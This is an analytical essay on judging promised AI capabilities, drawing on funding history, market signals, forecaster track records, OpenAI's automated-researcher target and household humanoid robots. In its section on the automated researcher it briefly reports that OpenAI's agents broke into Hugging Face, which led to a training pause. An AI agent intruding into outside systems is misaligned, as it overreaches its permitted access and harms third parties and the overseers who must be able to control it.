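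| Fifth Generation (1982) | Over $400 million | Logic programs for small problems | Fast logic machines, but no fluent conversation | Language models, about 30 years late |
| Strategic Computing's vehicle (1983) | Part of $1 billion | Road-following in easy conditions | Cancelled | Driverless cars with neural networks, laser sensors and maps |
| Strategic Computing's speech recognition (1983) | Part of $1 billion | A statistical method and an error count | Goals met or exceeded | Much better systems with neural networks |
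| Driverless cars (2015) | About $100 billion by 2022 | Test cars that needed less and less help | Dates missed | Services in selected cities |
| Manhattan Project (1942) | $2 billion | Measurements of fission, then a chain reaction | Bombs in 1945 | |
| Apollo (1961) | $25 billion | Rockets that carried people into orbit | Landing in 1969 | |
| Neural networks (1986) | Little | A method that worked on small images | No dates promised | Breakthrough in 2012 |

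Funded programmes produced the promised capability more reliably when researchers already had a method they could test and improve. Programmes that had only a demonstration on examples the researchers had picked themselves produced a great deal of research but not the promised capability.

We can't estimate how often such programmes succeed from eight hand-picked cases. The third column is also easier to fill in when the result is known. In 1954 an observer could reasonably have said that a weak version of machine translation existed. But the second half of the test from the earlier discussion of obstacles is whether the weak version keeps improving. By 1964 it was clear that translation of ordinary text had not improved nearly as fast as promised, whereas the driverless cars of 2015 and 2016 were clearly getting better on real roads.

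### Do we remember only the failures?

A defender of big promises could say, with some truth, that this history is unfair because people remember the failures but stop calling the successes AI. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) reports the computer scientist James Hendler's view that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems after industry had found uses for them. People also repeated for decades that machine translation had failed, although Georgetown's system was in use at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory and at a European nuclear research centre by the time ALPAC condemned it.

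To avoid this bias, we can look at all the projects that a programme funded at the same time and for the same purpose. Strategic Computing roughly fits this description. Its work on speech recognition and military planning succeeded, while its work on vision and general-purpose expert systems disappointed. So funding a technology while it is still uncertain doesn't mean it will fail.

People remember successful programmes such as Apollo better than failed ones such as the American nuclear-powered bomber. The United States spent about 15 years and $1 billion on the bomber, and engineers did run jet engines from a reactor on the ground. Although the physics was known and the budget was large, they never found a way to protect the crew without making the aircraft too heavy to be useful. Kennedy cancelled the project in March 1961, two months before he proposed the Moon landing.

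Computers now translate, converse and drive, so many of the "failures" could be described as merely early. This is a good argument against anyone who said that these things were impossible, but later success doesn't fulfil the original promises, which had dates and relied on particular methods. Google's neural networks in 2016 would not have repaid someone who invested in hand-written translation rules in 1956. Bar-Hillel (1962) reported that some researchers saw no way out of the impasse without "a radical change in the whole approach", and they were right.

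### Did the early money help?

Some of the early funding clearly contributed to later systems that worked. Carnegie Mellon kept its research vehicles running after DARPA cancelled its larger vehicle project. In the late 1980s a student there, Dean Pomerleau, trained a small neural network to steer by watching a person drive, partly with Strategic Computing money. In 1995 one of the university's vehicles steered itself for 98% of a journey across the United States. Chris Urmson, a Carnegie Mellon engineer, later led Google's driverless car project. Peter Toma, who left Georgetown's translation project in 1962, went on to develop Systran, which the US Air Force and the European Commission used for decades.

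Other money left little behind. Hardly anyone adopted the Fifth Generation's logic machines, although the engineers who built them gained experience in parallel computing.

Funding a goal that is not yet feasible can also delay useful tools that are. Bar-Hillel complained that sponsors who expected full automation had neglected partly automated systems that were already well understood. ALPAC found that simple computer-made glossaries were helping translators at a German military agency. Translators elsewhere could probably have had such tools years earlier.

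A bigger worry is that disappointment also cuts off funding for good research. AI researchers call these collapses in funding "AI winters", and usually date them to the mid-1970s and to the late 1980s or early 1990s. A critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 preceded deep cuts in Britain. According to Wilson, Hendler thinks American cuts in the 1970s took five to ten years to have their full effect, because approved projects kept running. In machine translation, the ALPAC report ended most American government funding for about twenty years, and Hutchins recalls that interest in the subject became almost shameful.

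These winters may not have delayed today's AI by much. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, considers the term "winter" misleading because AI is a bundle of technologies, and work on many of them continued while funding was low. Hutchins points out that Georgetown's project had lost its funding by 1963, three years before ALPAC reported. The methods that eventually worked needed far more text and computing power than anyone had in 1970. The longest avoidable delay was probably in neural networks, which received little money in the 1990s and 2000s. With more funding, researchers might have tried larger networks then.

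It is hard to judge what else the money could have bought. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, contrasts Strategic Computing with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed at about the same time with almost no financial support, and wonders what would have happened if DARPA had backed networking instead. But the Web could be developed so cheaply because it ran on the internet, which DARPA had already paid to develop in the 1970s.

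ALPAC didn't want research to stop. Its chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the study of language with computers, at four or five centres, without asking them for practical translation. The linguist Victor Yngve had told the committee that translation required basic knowledge "that we simply don't have at the moment", and that nobody could say how soon it would be found. Pierce's proposal would have funded the search for that knowledge without promising when it would succeed.

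## Weigh what investors, companies and forecasters say

ALPAC had government money and two years to find out what translation programs could do. Most people judging a promised AI capability have neither, so they rely on share prices, company announcements and published forecasts. The people behind these sources may be wrong or have something to sell.

### What a share price is evidence of

A buyer may pay a high price for an AI company's shares because she thinks the promised system will exist, because she thinks this company will profit from it, or because she expects someone to pay even more next year. The price doesn't show which of these she believes.

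Suppose a promised system would be worth $2 trillion to the company that controlled it. An investor who gives the system a 50% chance of existing, and this company a 10% chance of controlling it if it does, would value the company at $100 billion (0.5 × 0.1 × $2 trillion). So would an investor who gives the system only a 5% chance but is certain that this company would control it. Investors can therefore agree on a company's value even when their estimates of whether the system will exist differ tenfold. Someone who expects to sell her shares at a $130 billion valuation next year doesn't need an opinion about the system.

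A share price can even fall because AI has improved. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, nearly $600 billion, after investors realized how cheaply DeepSeek had built its reasoning model. The model was an advance in AI, but it made investors doubt that developers would keep buying so many chips.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major models. They found little unusual movement in Nvidia's share price or the S&P 500 around those dates. If share prices closely tracked expectations about capability, the releases would probably have moved them more.

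Anthropic's share price has varied far more than its models' abilities could have. The company listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, and the price reached $115.10 that day. Over the next six days it fell 36% to $73.85, and it then rose 44% to close at $106.45 on 30 November. Nothing known about Claude's abilities changed on that scale during those eleven days.

### Interest rates as a forecast

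Interest rates may be a better guide than shares, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. By transformative AI they mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Their measure is the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. The reasoning is:

1. People save because they expect to want the money later.
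2. If they expected AI to make them much richer, they would save less and borrow more today.
3. If they expected AI to kill everyone, saving would be pointless too.
4. Either way, less money would be available to lend, and real interest rates would rise.

Share prices are an unclear guide to what investors expect from AI, because hope of rapid growth raises expected profits while fear of extinction lowers them. Higher interest rates also make distant profits worth less today.

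An earlier online post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish uses a standard formula from economics:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people discount the future (including the chance that they won't live to see it), *σ* is how strongly they prefer steady consumption, and *g* is the growth rate. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%. Real rates in their data had never exceeded 5%, and the American 30-year rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also cited interest rates in support of its forecast.

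There is some evidence that people save and invest less when they expect to die early. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, savings rose when a new AIDS treatment gave people longer to live. Bond investors worried about AI may react less strongly, because they are responding to an argument rather than a diagnosis or a treatment.

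A more serious objection is that the gains may be uneven. Chow and colleagues reply that interest rates depend mostly on the wealthy, who would still want to spend their future riches early. But a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), gives the opposite result. In it, AI automates most work and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen when wealth shifts to people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer. In an earlier model, Maresca (2025) had found that expectations of transformative AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough, because households would race to accumulate wealth. He got both results by changing the assumptions, so we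 can't use the formula alone to work out what investors expect.

The data also fit poorly with the simple argument, which predicts that good news about AI should raise bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi found that US government bond yields fell around model releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall came mainly around the 17 releases that coincided with Metaculus forecasters moving their forecast date for AGI earlier. The result is strongest in the 15 trading days on either side of a release. Over a longer window, it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

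Investors may have lowered their estimates of growth, or of the chance of an extreme outcome. Howard Kung and James Paron, whose work appears in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer another explanation, that AI-driven growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

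The American 10-year real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. At an auction on 19 November 2026 it was 2.903%, the highest at any auction of that maturity since 2002, according to *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026). This rise weakens any case against transformative AI that relied on low real rates.

At a real interest rate of 1.6%, an investor pays roughly $85 today for $100 in ten years, adjusted for inflation. At 2.9%, the price is about $75, or 12% less. Suppose the whole drop came from investors who thought the $100 might be worthless to them by then, because everyone would be either dead or extremely rich, and that nobody had considered this in 2022. Investors would now be putting the chance of it happening within ten years at roughly 12%.

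That is probably much too high, because the rise has ordinary causes. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) links it to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. The American government expected to borrow about $1.9 trillion in the year. Buyers want a better return when so many bonds are for sale, whatever they think of AGI. On a podcast in March, Halperin himself was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth weren't yet showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)).

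Interest rates are therefore weak evidence against explosive growth in the next few years, since even 2.9% is far below 31%. They provide almost no evidence about narrower promises, because an AI system could do most of an accountant's work without changing the whole economy's growth rate by even one percentage point.

### The autumn of 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published its finding that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. The same day, technology companies in the Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). On 20 November, METR published an updated chart showing time horizons still growing exponentially, and Nvidia's shares fell 14%. By that evening, Nvidia had lost 47.5% of its value since 6 October, and the broader Nasdaq Composite had lost 17.9% (Bomey, *Nvidia shares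 plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, 2026).

Journalists and analysts gave several reasons for the fall, and none of them was that AI had stopped improving.

- **Debt.** Companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres. CNA (2026) reported that the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had risen to almost 18%. The cost of insuring against a default by Oracle or Alphabet reached a record.
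- **Returns on spending.** Investors doubted that the data centres would earn back their cost. The server maker HPE raised its revenue forecast and its shares fell 16.3% anyway.
- **The midterm elections.** The Democrats won, and voters backed local bans on new data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk.
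- **Nvidia's leadership.** The chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job in a scandal and then got it back. Reuters also reported that the American securities regulator was investigating the company's accounting.

Inflation and the prospect of higher interest rates added to the pressure. These explanations deserve some suspicion, because reporters have to explain every large fall on the day it happens. But several facts are hard to reconcile with a loss of faith in the technology itself. Nvidia reported strong earnings and raised its revenue outlook in the week its shares collapsed, and the American economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, driven by business investment (Bomey (2026), in *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades*).

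Prices then recovered quickly. The Nasdaq Composite finished November down only 3.8%, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. But on 1 December Nvidia's shares were about 34% below their peak.

That day a claim about capability did move the market. Anthropic said that its models had found a theoretical way to solve mathematical problems that encryption depends on, although nobody could yet use it for a practical attack (The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026)). Anthropic's shares first fell more than 4% and then rose 5.2%. Later that week, according to cash.ch's *Aktien New York Schluss*, they reached a record high, some cyber-security companies gained up to 14%, and Bitcoin, which relies on encryption, fell to its lowest price in more than two years. Investors were working out who would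 gain or lose, and on the first morning they disagreed about whether Anthropic would benefit.

Investor enthusiasm and AI capability can move in opposite directions for weeks, mainly because changes in investment take time to affect capability. Developers trained the models that impressed METR in November on chips bought in earlier years, and those chips keep working when investors sell Nvidia shares.

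A long funding drought would be different because it would make computing more expensive for AI developers. Suppose a company like CoreWeave borrows $1 billion to buy chips that stay useful for three years. It has to earn back about $333 million a year, plus interest. If the interest rate rises from 6% to 18%, annual interest rises from $60 million to $180 million, and the company must charge developers about 30% more rent. Developers would then get less computing for the same money, and Whitfill and colleagues' rule suggests that time horizons would grow more slowly. In the Bank of America survey that Stringham cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest builders of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months. If those managers are right, and if UBS is right about 2028, the effects on capability would appear mostly in 2028 and later, so continued improvement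 in 2027 wouldn't show that funding didn't matter.

### When the capability on sale did not exist

Investors have also paid for capabilities that a company only pretended to have. Theranos, a blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million. In 2018, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Theranos's machine could run only a small number of tests and that the company had processed most patients' samples on analysers made by other companies. In January 2022, a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors, and another jury convicted her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, that July. An appeals court upheld both convictions in 2025.

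An investor could have asked for two samples from each of a hundred patients, sent one to Theranos and the other to an ordinary laboratory, and compared the results. An outsider would have had to watch which machine Theranos used, because the company could have run its samples on a competitor's analyser and made its own machine look accurate.

The shopping app Nate was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any website. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million while the software completed effectively none of the purchases by itself, and that workers in the Philippines filled in the forms by hand. Prosecutors still have to prove this. A simple test would have been to place a thousand orders in the same minute, which software could handle but which would put a call centre hours behind.

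In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that the system removed the need for people to take orders, but most orders needed a person's help. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings. Its investors should have asked what share of orders the system handled without human help, because any properly stated promise includes that information.

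Official records do little to support Builder.ai's reputation for faking its AI. The London company, which Microsoft had backed, promised that an AI assistant called Natasha would make it easy for anyone to order an app. After the company entered insolvency proceedings in 2025, a story spread online that 700 engineers in India had been pretending to be Natasha, but former engineers disputed it. A company can become insolvent whether or not its software works. The press also reported that Builder.ai had overstated its sales, but that concerns its accounts rather than its AI. An investor could have checked the sales by matching invoices with customers' payments, and checked Natasha by ordering a simple app on the condition that no programmer worked on it.

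Someone without expert knowledge of AI can make any of these checks, but only with the company's permission. A refusal is informative. Companies can have honest reasons for secrecy, as with the details that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, but they can let an outsider watch a test without revealing how the system works.

### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Forecasters have been too optimistic about AI and too pessimistic about it, sometimes in the same year.

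| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Paid forecasters, 2021 | A best score of 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 | 50.3% |
| Superforecasters and AI experts, 2022 | AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 (superforecasters) or 2030 (experts) | Two companies' systems reached the gold standard in July 2025 |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained only on text wouldn't learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 |
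| Bryan Caplan, economist, January 2023 | A bet that AI wouldn't reliably earn top marks in his exams before 2029 | GPT-4 earned an A on one within three months |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | No such system is generally accepted to exist |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, March 2025 | AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months | False for the industry as a whole, though Amodei later said it was true of many teams at Anthropic |
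| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | About 75% |

*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In early 2026 they graded their own predictions for 2025. Measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and most of their descriptions of events were about right. They may have graded themselves leniently, but anyone can check the grades because the predictions had numbers and dates. In the scenario, AI outperforms the best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months, until early 2028. Kokotajlo had pushed his own estimate back to around 2030 by late 2025, but he recently returned to 2027.

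Amodei's forecast about code shows how much depends on the wording. He didn't say whose code he meant, so he could point to his own company when the six months were up. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes another of his remarks, that AGI "could come as early as 2026". That year is nearly over and AGI hasn't arrived by any widely accepted standard. The forecast didn't fail, because he said only that AGI "could" come, but he deserves no credit for a forecast that couldn't have failed.

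Sceptics have been right on some questions. In March 2024 Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of the year there would be several models about as good as GPT-4, price wars, either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no reliable way to stop models from making things up. Nearly all of that happened, although OpenAI's o1, released in September, was a bigger advance than he expected.

In the table, people expected AI to take longer to pass a particular test than it did, even when they had no stake in the result and a good record on other subjects. The optimistic forecasts that failed were mostly about AI doing a whole job, or doing it everywhere. This fits the gap between METR's chart and the records of real use at OpenAI and Google. Seven forecasts that people remember are a poor sample, but they give some reason to distrust both a sceptic who says that AI won't pass some test for ten years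 and an executive who says that it will replace a profession in two.

### How far to discount for interest

The computer scientist Kristian Kersting gave Barfield the usual reason for doubting company heads, that they have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested a more innocent explanation for their optimism, that people who think current techniques are very powerful are more likely to work at the companies developing them.

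These biases need different corrections. A financial motive affects what people say, so it helps to find statements they made under oath, in private or against their own interest. Tesla's engineer testified that the famous video was staged, and OpenAI published figures showing that its agents failed most of the longer research tasks. Both deserve more weight than either company's advertising. Selection affects who is speaking, even when everyone is sincere. If a thousand employees of AI companies honestly expect AGI by 2030, their opinions are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence, since many took the job because they already expected it. Academics who stayed at universities because they thought the companies were on the wrong track are selected in the same way.

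Critics have interests too. LeCun runs a company built on the claim that language models are a dead end, and a commentator with a large following as a sceptic would lose some of those followers if he changed his mind. People with no stake can also be wrong, as the superforecasters were about the date for the Olympiad.

It is reasonable to give almost no weight to a forecast from someone who stands to gain from it, since he would probably have made it whether or not it was true, and close to full weight to any measurement he publishes that outsiders can repeat. If a forecaster has a track record, readers can use it instead of guessing at his motives. In 2015 Musk predicted a self-driving car in two years, but it took about ten, five times as long. Progress ran at about two-thirds of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, so the waits it forecast would be about one and a half times as long. With the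 same errors, a three-year forecast would become fifteen years for Musk and four and a half for Kokotajlo's group, which wrote *AI 2027*. These multipliers are rough, and they don't help if the forecaster's method will never work, because they assume he is wrong only about speed.

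## Two current promises judged from start to finish

OpenAI has promised an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and several companies have promised humanoid robots that will do housework. Both have attracted huge sums. The researcher would work entirely on computers, where failed experiments are cheap and quick to repeat, while the robot would have to handle wet plates and work around small children.

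### What OpenAI has promised for March 2028

OpenAI announced the target in a livestream in October 2025. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that Altman spoke of a "legitimate AI researcher" that could handle entire research projects. According to The Decoder, OpenAI planned a fully autonomous system for March 2028. Its wording had become more modest by September 2026, when it described its aim as a researcher "that can work under human supervision", although Fortune (2026) still took the target to mean a system that could set its own research questions.

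None of these versions settles how large a project must be, how often the system must succeed, who judges the results or how much supervision is allowed. OpenAI could declare success with a system that writes passable papers on topics its staff choose, and a critic could deny success for as long as the company employed any researchers. The promise therefore needs splitting into two versions that can fail:

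- **Supervised researcher.** An outside body picks twenty unpublished research questions, each of which took people several months. The system gets the question, a computing budget and an hour a week of a supervisor's time. Expert reviewers who don't know who did the work accept at least ten of its papers by the standards of a leading conference.
- **Independent researcher.** The system also chooses its own questions, has no supervisor, and does as well over a year as a good research group.

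In both versions, the work may cost no more than the human team did. The test is due on 31 March 2028. Each paper needs several reviewers because reviewers can disagree. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

### The research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached an intermediate goal, an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

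OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows this, since even a good intern asks for help. But the company's headline success rates only cover tasks of up to eight hours, so the published evidence does not fully support a claim about tasks that take a few working days.

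In the 18 November update, agents working alone still failed most tasks of two to eight hours, and their success rates varied widely by type of work. TechRadar lists 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

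OpenAI also asked its researchers who had supplied the main ideas behind two recent models. The pretraining staff, who handle the initial training on text, credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the update, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

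The work agents do has grown much faster than their share of the ideas. Agent time per researcher rose elevenfold between May and October, from half a working day to 5.7 working days per calendar day. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day, or some $600,000 over 250 working days.

By OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's capability index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, not eleven times higher. The two versions of the index may differ, and most of the growth in agent use is too recent to have affected many finished models. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat agent hours as a measure of progress.

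### Two research questions, two rejections

The best outside evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so agents could not look up the answers. One question was how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

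Each question went to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, except with one bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. This surprised the study's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

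The agents' problem was choosing what to do next. Both authors thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several ways to detect unfamiliar data, and when they failed, it concluded that no such method could work. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

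The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon reach runaway self-improvement. The team published its reviews and much of the raw record, so critics can check them for bias. It also repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures.

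The models tested are a bigger limitation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger ones since, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's best model at the time because the company had restricted the model's abilities in AI research. The study shows that engineering skill doesn't guarantee research judgment, but the rejections it reports are weak evidence about what an agent will do in 2028.

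### What holds the automated researcher back

No natural law or theorem stands in the way, since people do AI research. The choice is therefore between missing resources and missing knowledge.

Money was not the obstacle in this experiment. Both Claude agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol spent the whole sum in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, so it had little left when it scaled one up. A larger budget might have helped it somewhat, though less than a better plan would have.

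The main obstacle seems to be judging which research is worth continuing. If an agent completes a task half the time and its failures are independent, at least one of four attempts will succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). But someone or something still has to recognise the good attempt. A test can often do that in programming, but in open-ended research OpenAI's staff do it, and some of them complain that agents lack "research taste".

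AI reviewers might eventually take over this job. In the study they rejected the agents' bad papers, which is encouraging, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. A test of whether they can recognise quality would have to include good papers as well as bad ones.

More money could help here by paying for examples of judgment. If each practice project cost $3,000 to run and took an expert two days to grade at $1,500 a day, ten thousand projects would cost $60 million and keep 80 experts busy for a year. OpenAI can easily afford that. Nobody knows whether an agent trained on those grades would learn judgment that works on new questions or only how to write papers that graders like. The obstacle is therefore partly missing knowledge, but researchers can look for it quickly and at low cost by the industry's standards.

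The engineering half of automated research is in much the same position as speech recognition was in the 1980s. Research judgment is closer to computer vision in that decade, because the only grades available for it are slow and noisy.

### A verdict on the automated researcher

By the rough calculation from OpenAI's records, its agents had a 50% chance in October of finishing a task of 2 hours 15 minutes, and that length was doubling about every five months. At that pace, it would reach about 24 hours, or three working days, by the end of March 2028. At twice that pace, it would reach about 250 hours, or six working weeks. The slower pace might be enough for a system whose supervisor checks each stage, but even the faster one would fall short of what an independent system needs to run projects lasting several months.

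| By 31 March 2028 | Likelihood | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces that it has met its target | 70–90% | It wrote the target, can interpret it, and declared the intern on time |
| The supervised researcher passes its test | 45–65% | Engineering already works and a person can correct some bad choices |
| The independent researcher passes its test | 10–30% | It needs judgment that agents have barely shown, over much longer projects |

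These ranges are judgements, and they allow for some deliberate delay. OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it could pause training again. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra that August, its researchers moved most of the freed computing to other models, so restricting one model need not slow all research. A longer pause could make the company miss the date even if the capability was feasible.

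Better evidence should arrive well before the deadline. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. Suppose someone has run ten such evaluations with the best models available by June 2027, and the original authors have accepted none of the results. If that outcome has a 15% chance when the supervised researcher is on course and a 70% chance when it isn't, an estimate of 55% should fall to about 21%. Three acceptances would be strong evidence that it is on course. OpenAI could also publish how often its agents need help on tasks lasting several days, and whether researchers outside pretraining have begun to credit them with ideas. If neither changes by the autumn of 2027, the lower end of the range for each test would be more reasonable.

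Readers who give more weight to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed will think these figures too low. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. Someone who agrees with that extrapolation might put the chance of the independent researcher above 50%.

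Naam gives reasons for a lower estimate, since the tasks that agents complete reliably inside OpenAI and Google still take people only minutes. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the training that made agents better at programming will also improve their judgment. Someone who thinks it will should expect the remaining gap to close quickly once agents can run most of the experiments needed to train their successors.

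### The robot that is supposed to do the housework

Promises about household robots are harder to judge, because companies sell the machine before it can do the whole job. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid called NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month, with deliveries to American homes due in 2026. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the *Wall Street Journal* that by then NEO would do most household tasks by itself, though the quality would vary at first. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that Tesla would probably be selling its Optimus robot to the public by the end of 2027, if it was reliable and safe enough. He has suggested a long-run price of $20,000 to $30,000.

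Investors have put billions of dollars into humanoid robots, according to Fortune (2025). Figure, a Californian rival of Tesla, raised more than $1 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion. Musk has said that Tesla's Optimus could generate $30 trillion in revenue, according to Brooks.

A fair test of a general-purpose household robot would take place in fifty ordinary homes it had never entered. In each, an outsider would choose ten everyday chores, such as changing a bed or clearing a table. The robot would have to complete 95% of the chores without a remote operator, without hurting anyone and in at most three times as long as a person would take. The robot would also have to cost no more than $30,000.

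NEO was far from this in October 2025. When the *Wall Street Journal*'s Joanna Stern tried it, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. 1X was open about the remote operation. Customers would agree to let operators see into their homes when the robot couldn't do a task, and the recordings would help train it.

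Tesla's record is another reason for caution. In January 2025 Musk was confident that several thousand Optimus robots would be doing useful work by the end of that year. A year later he told investors that Tesla's factories weren't yet using them in any material way. Scientific American reports that most humanoids were still learning from remote operators or in simulators.

### Brooks and the sense of touch

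The roboticist Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In September 2025 Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argued that the developers were collecting the wrong data. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training on huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language models.
2. In each case, engineers already knew how to record the signal and prepare it for learning. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech.
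3. People rely heavily on touch when they use their hands.
4. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.
5. Figure and Tesla were relying mainly on video of people doing chores, which leaves touch out.
6. So their robots would not learn human dexterity from that training, however much money paid for it.

Solid evidence supports the third step. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled, dropped matches and took about four times as long.

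But she did light it, even though she had spent her life learning to use her hands with touch. Someone who had always worked without touch might have found other methods. A reader of Brooks's essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she still couldn't do many factory jobs at a normal speed, and that nobody can find the right object in a dark bag by sight. So touch matters a lot for speed and for certain tasks, but the argument doesn't show that a robot needs it for every chore.

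Language models are an awkward precedent for Brooks. Many researchers thought that a machine could not handle language well without experience of the things words refer to, and he admits that the success of these models surprised him. Video might similarly contain more information about force than people expect. For example, a camera can record a sponge bulging, though not the back of a wet glass starting to slip.

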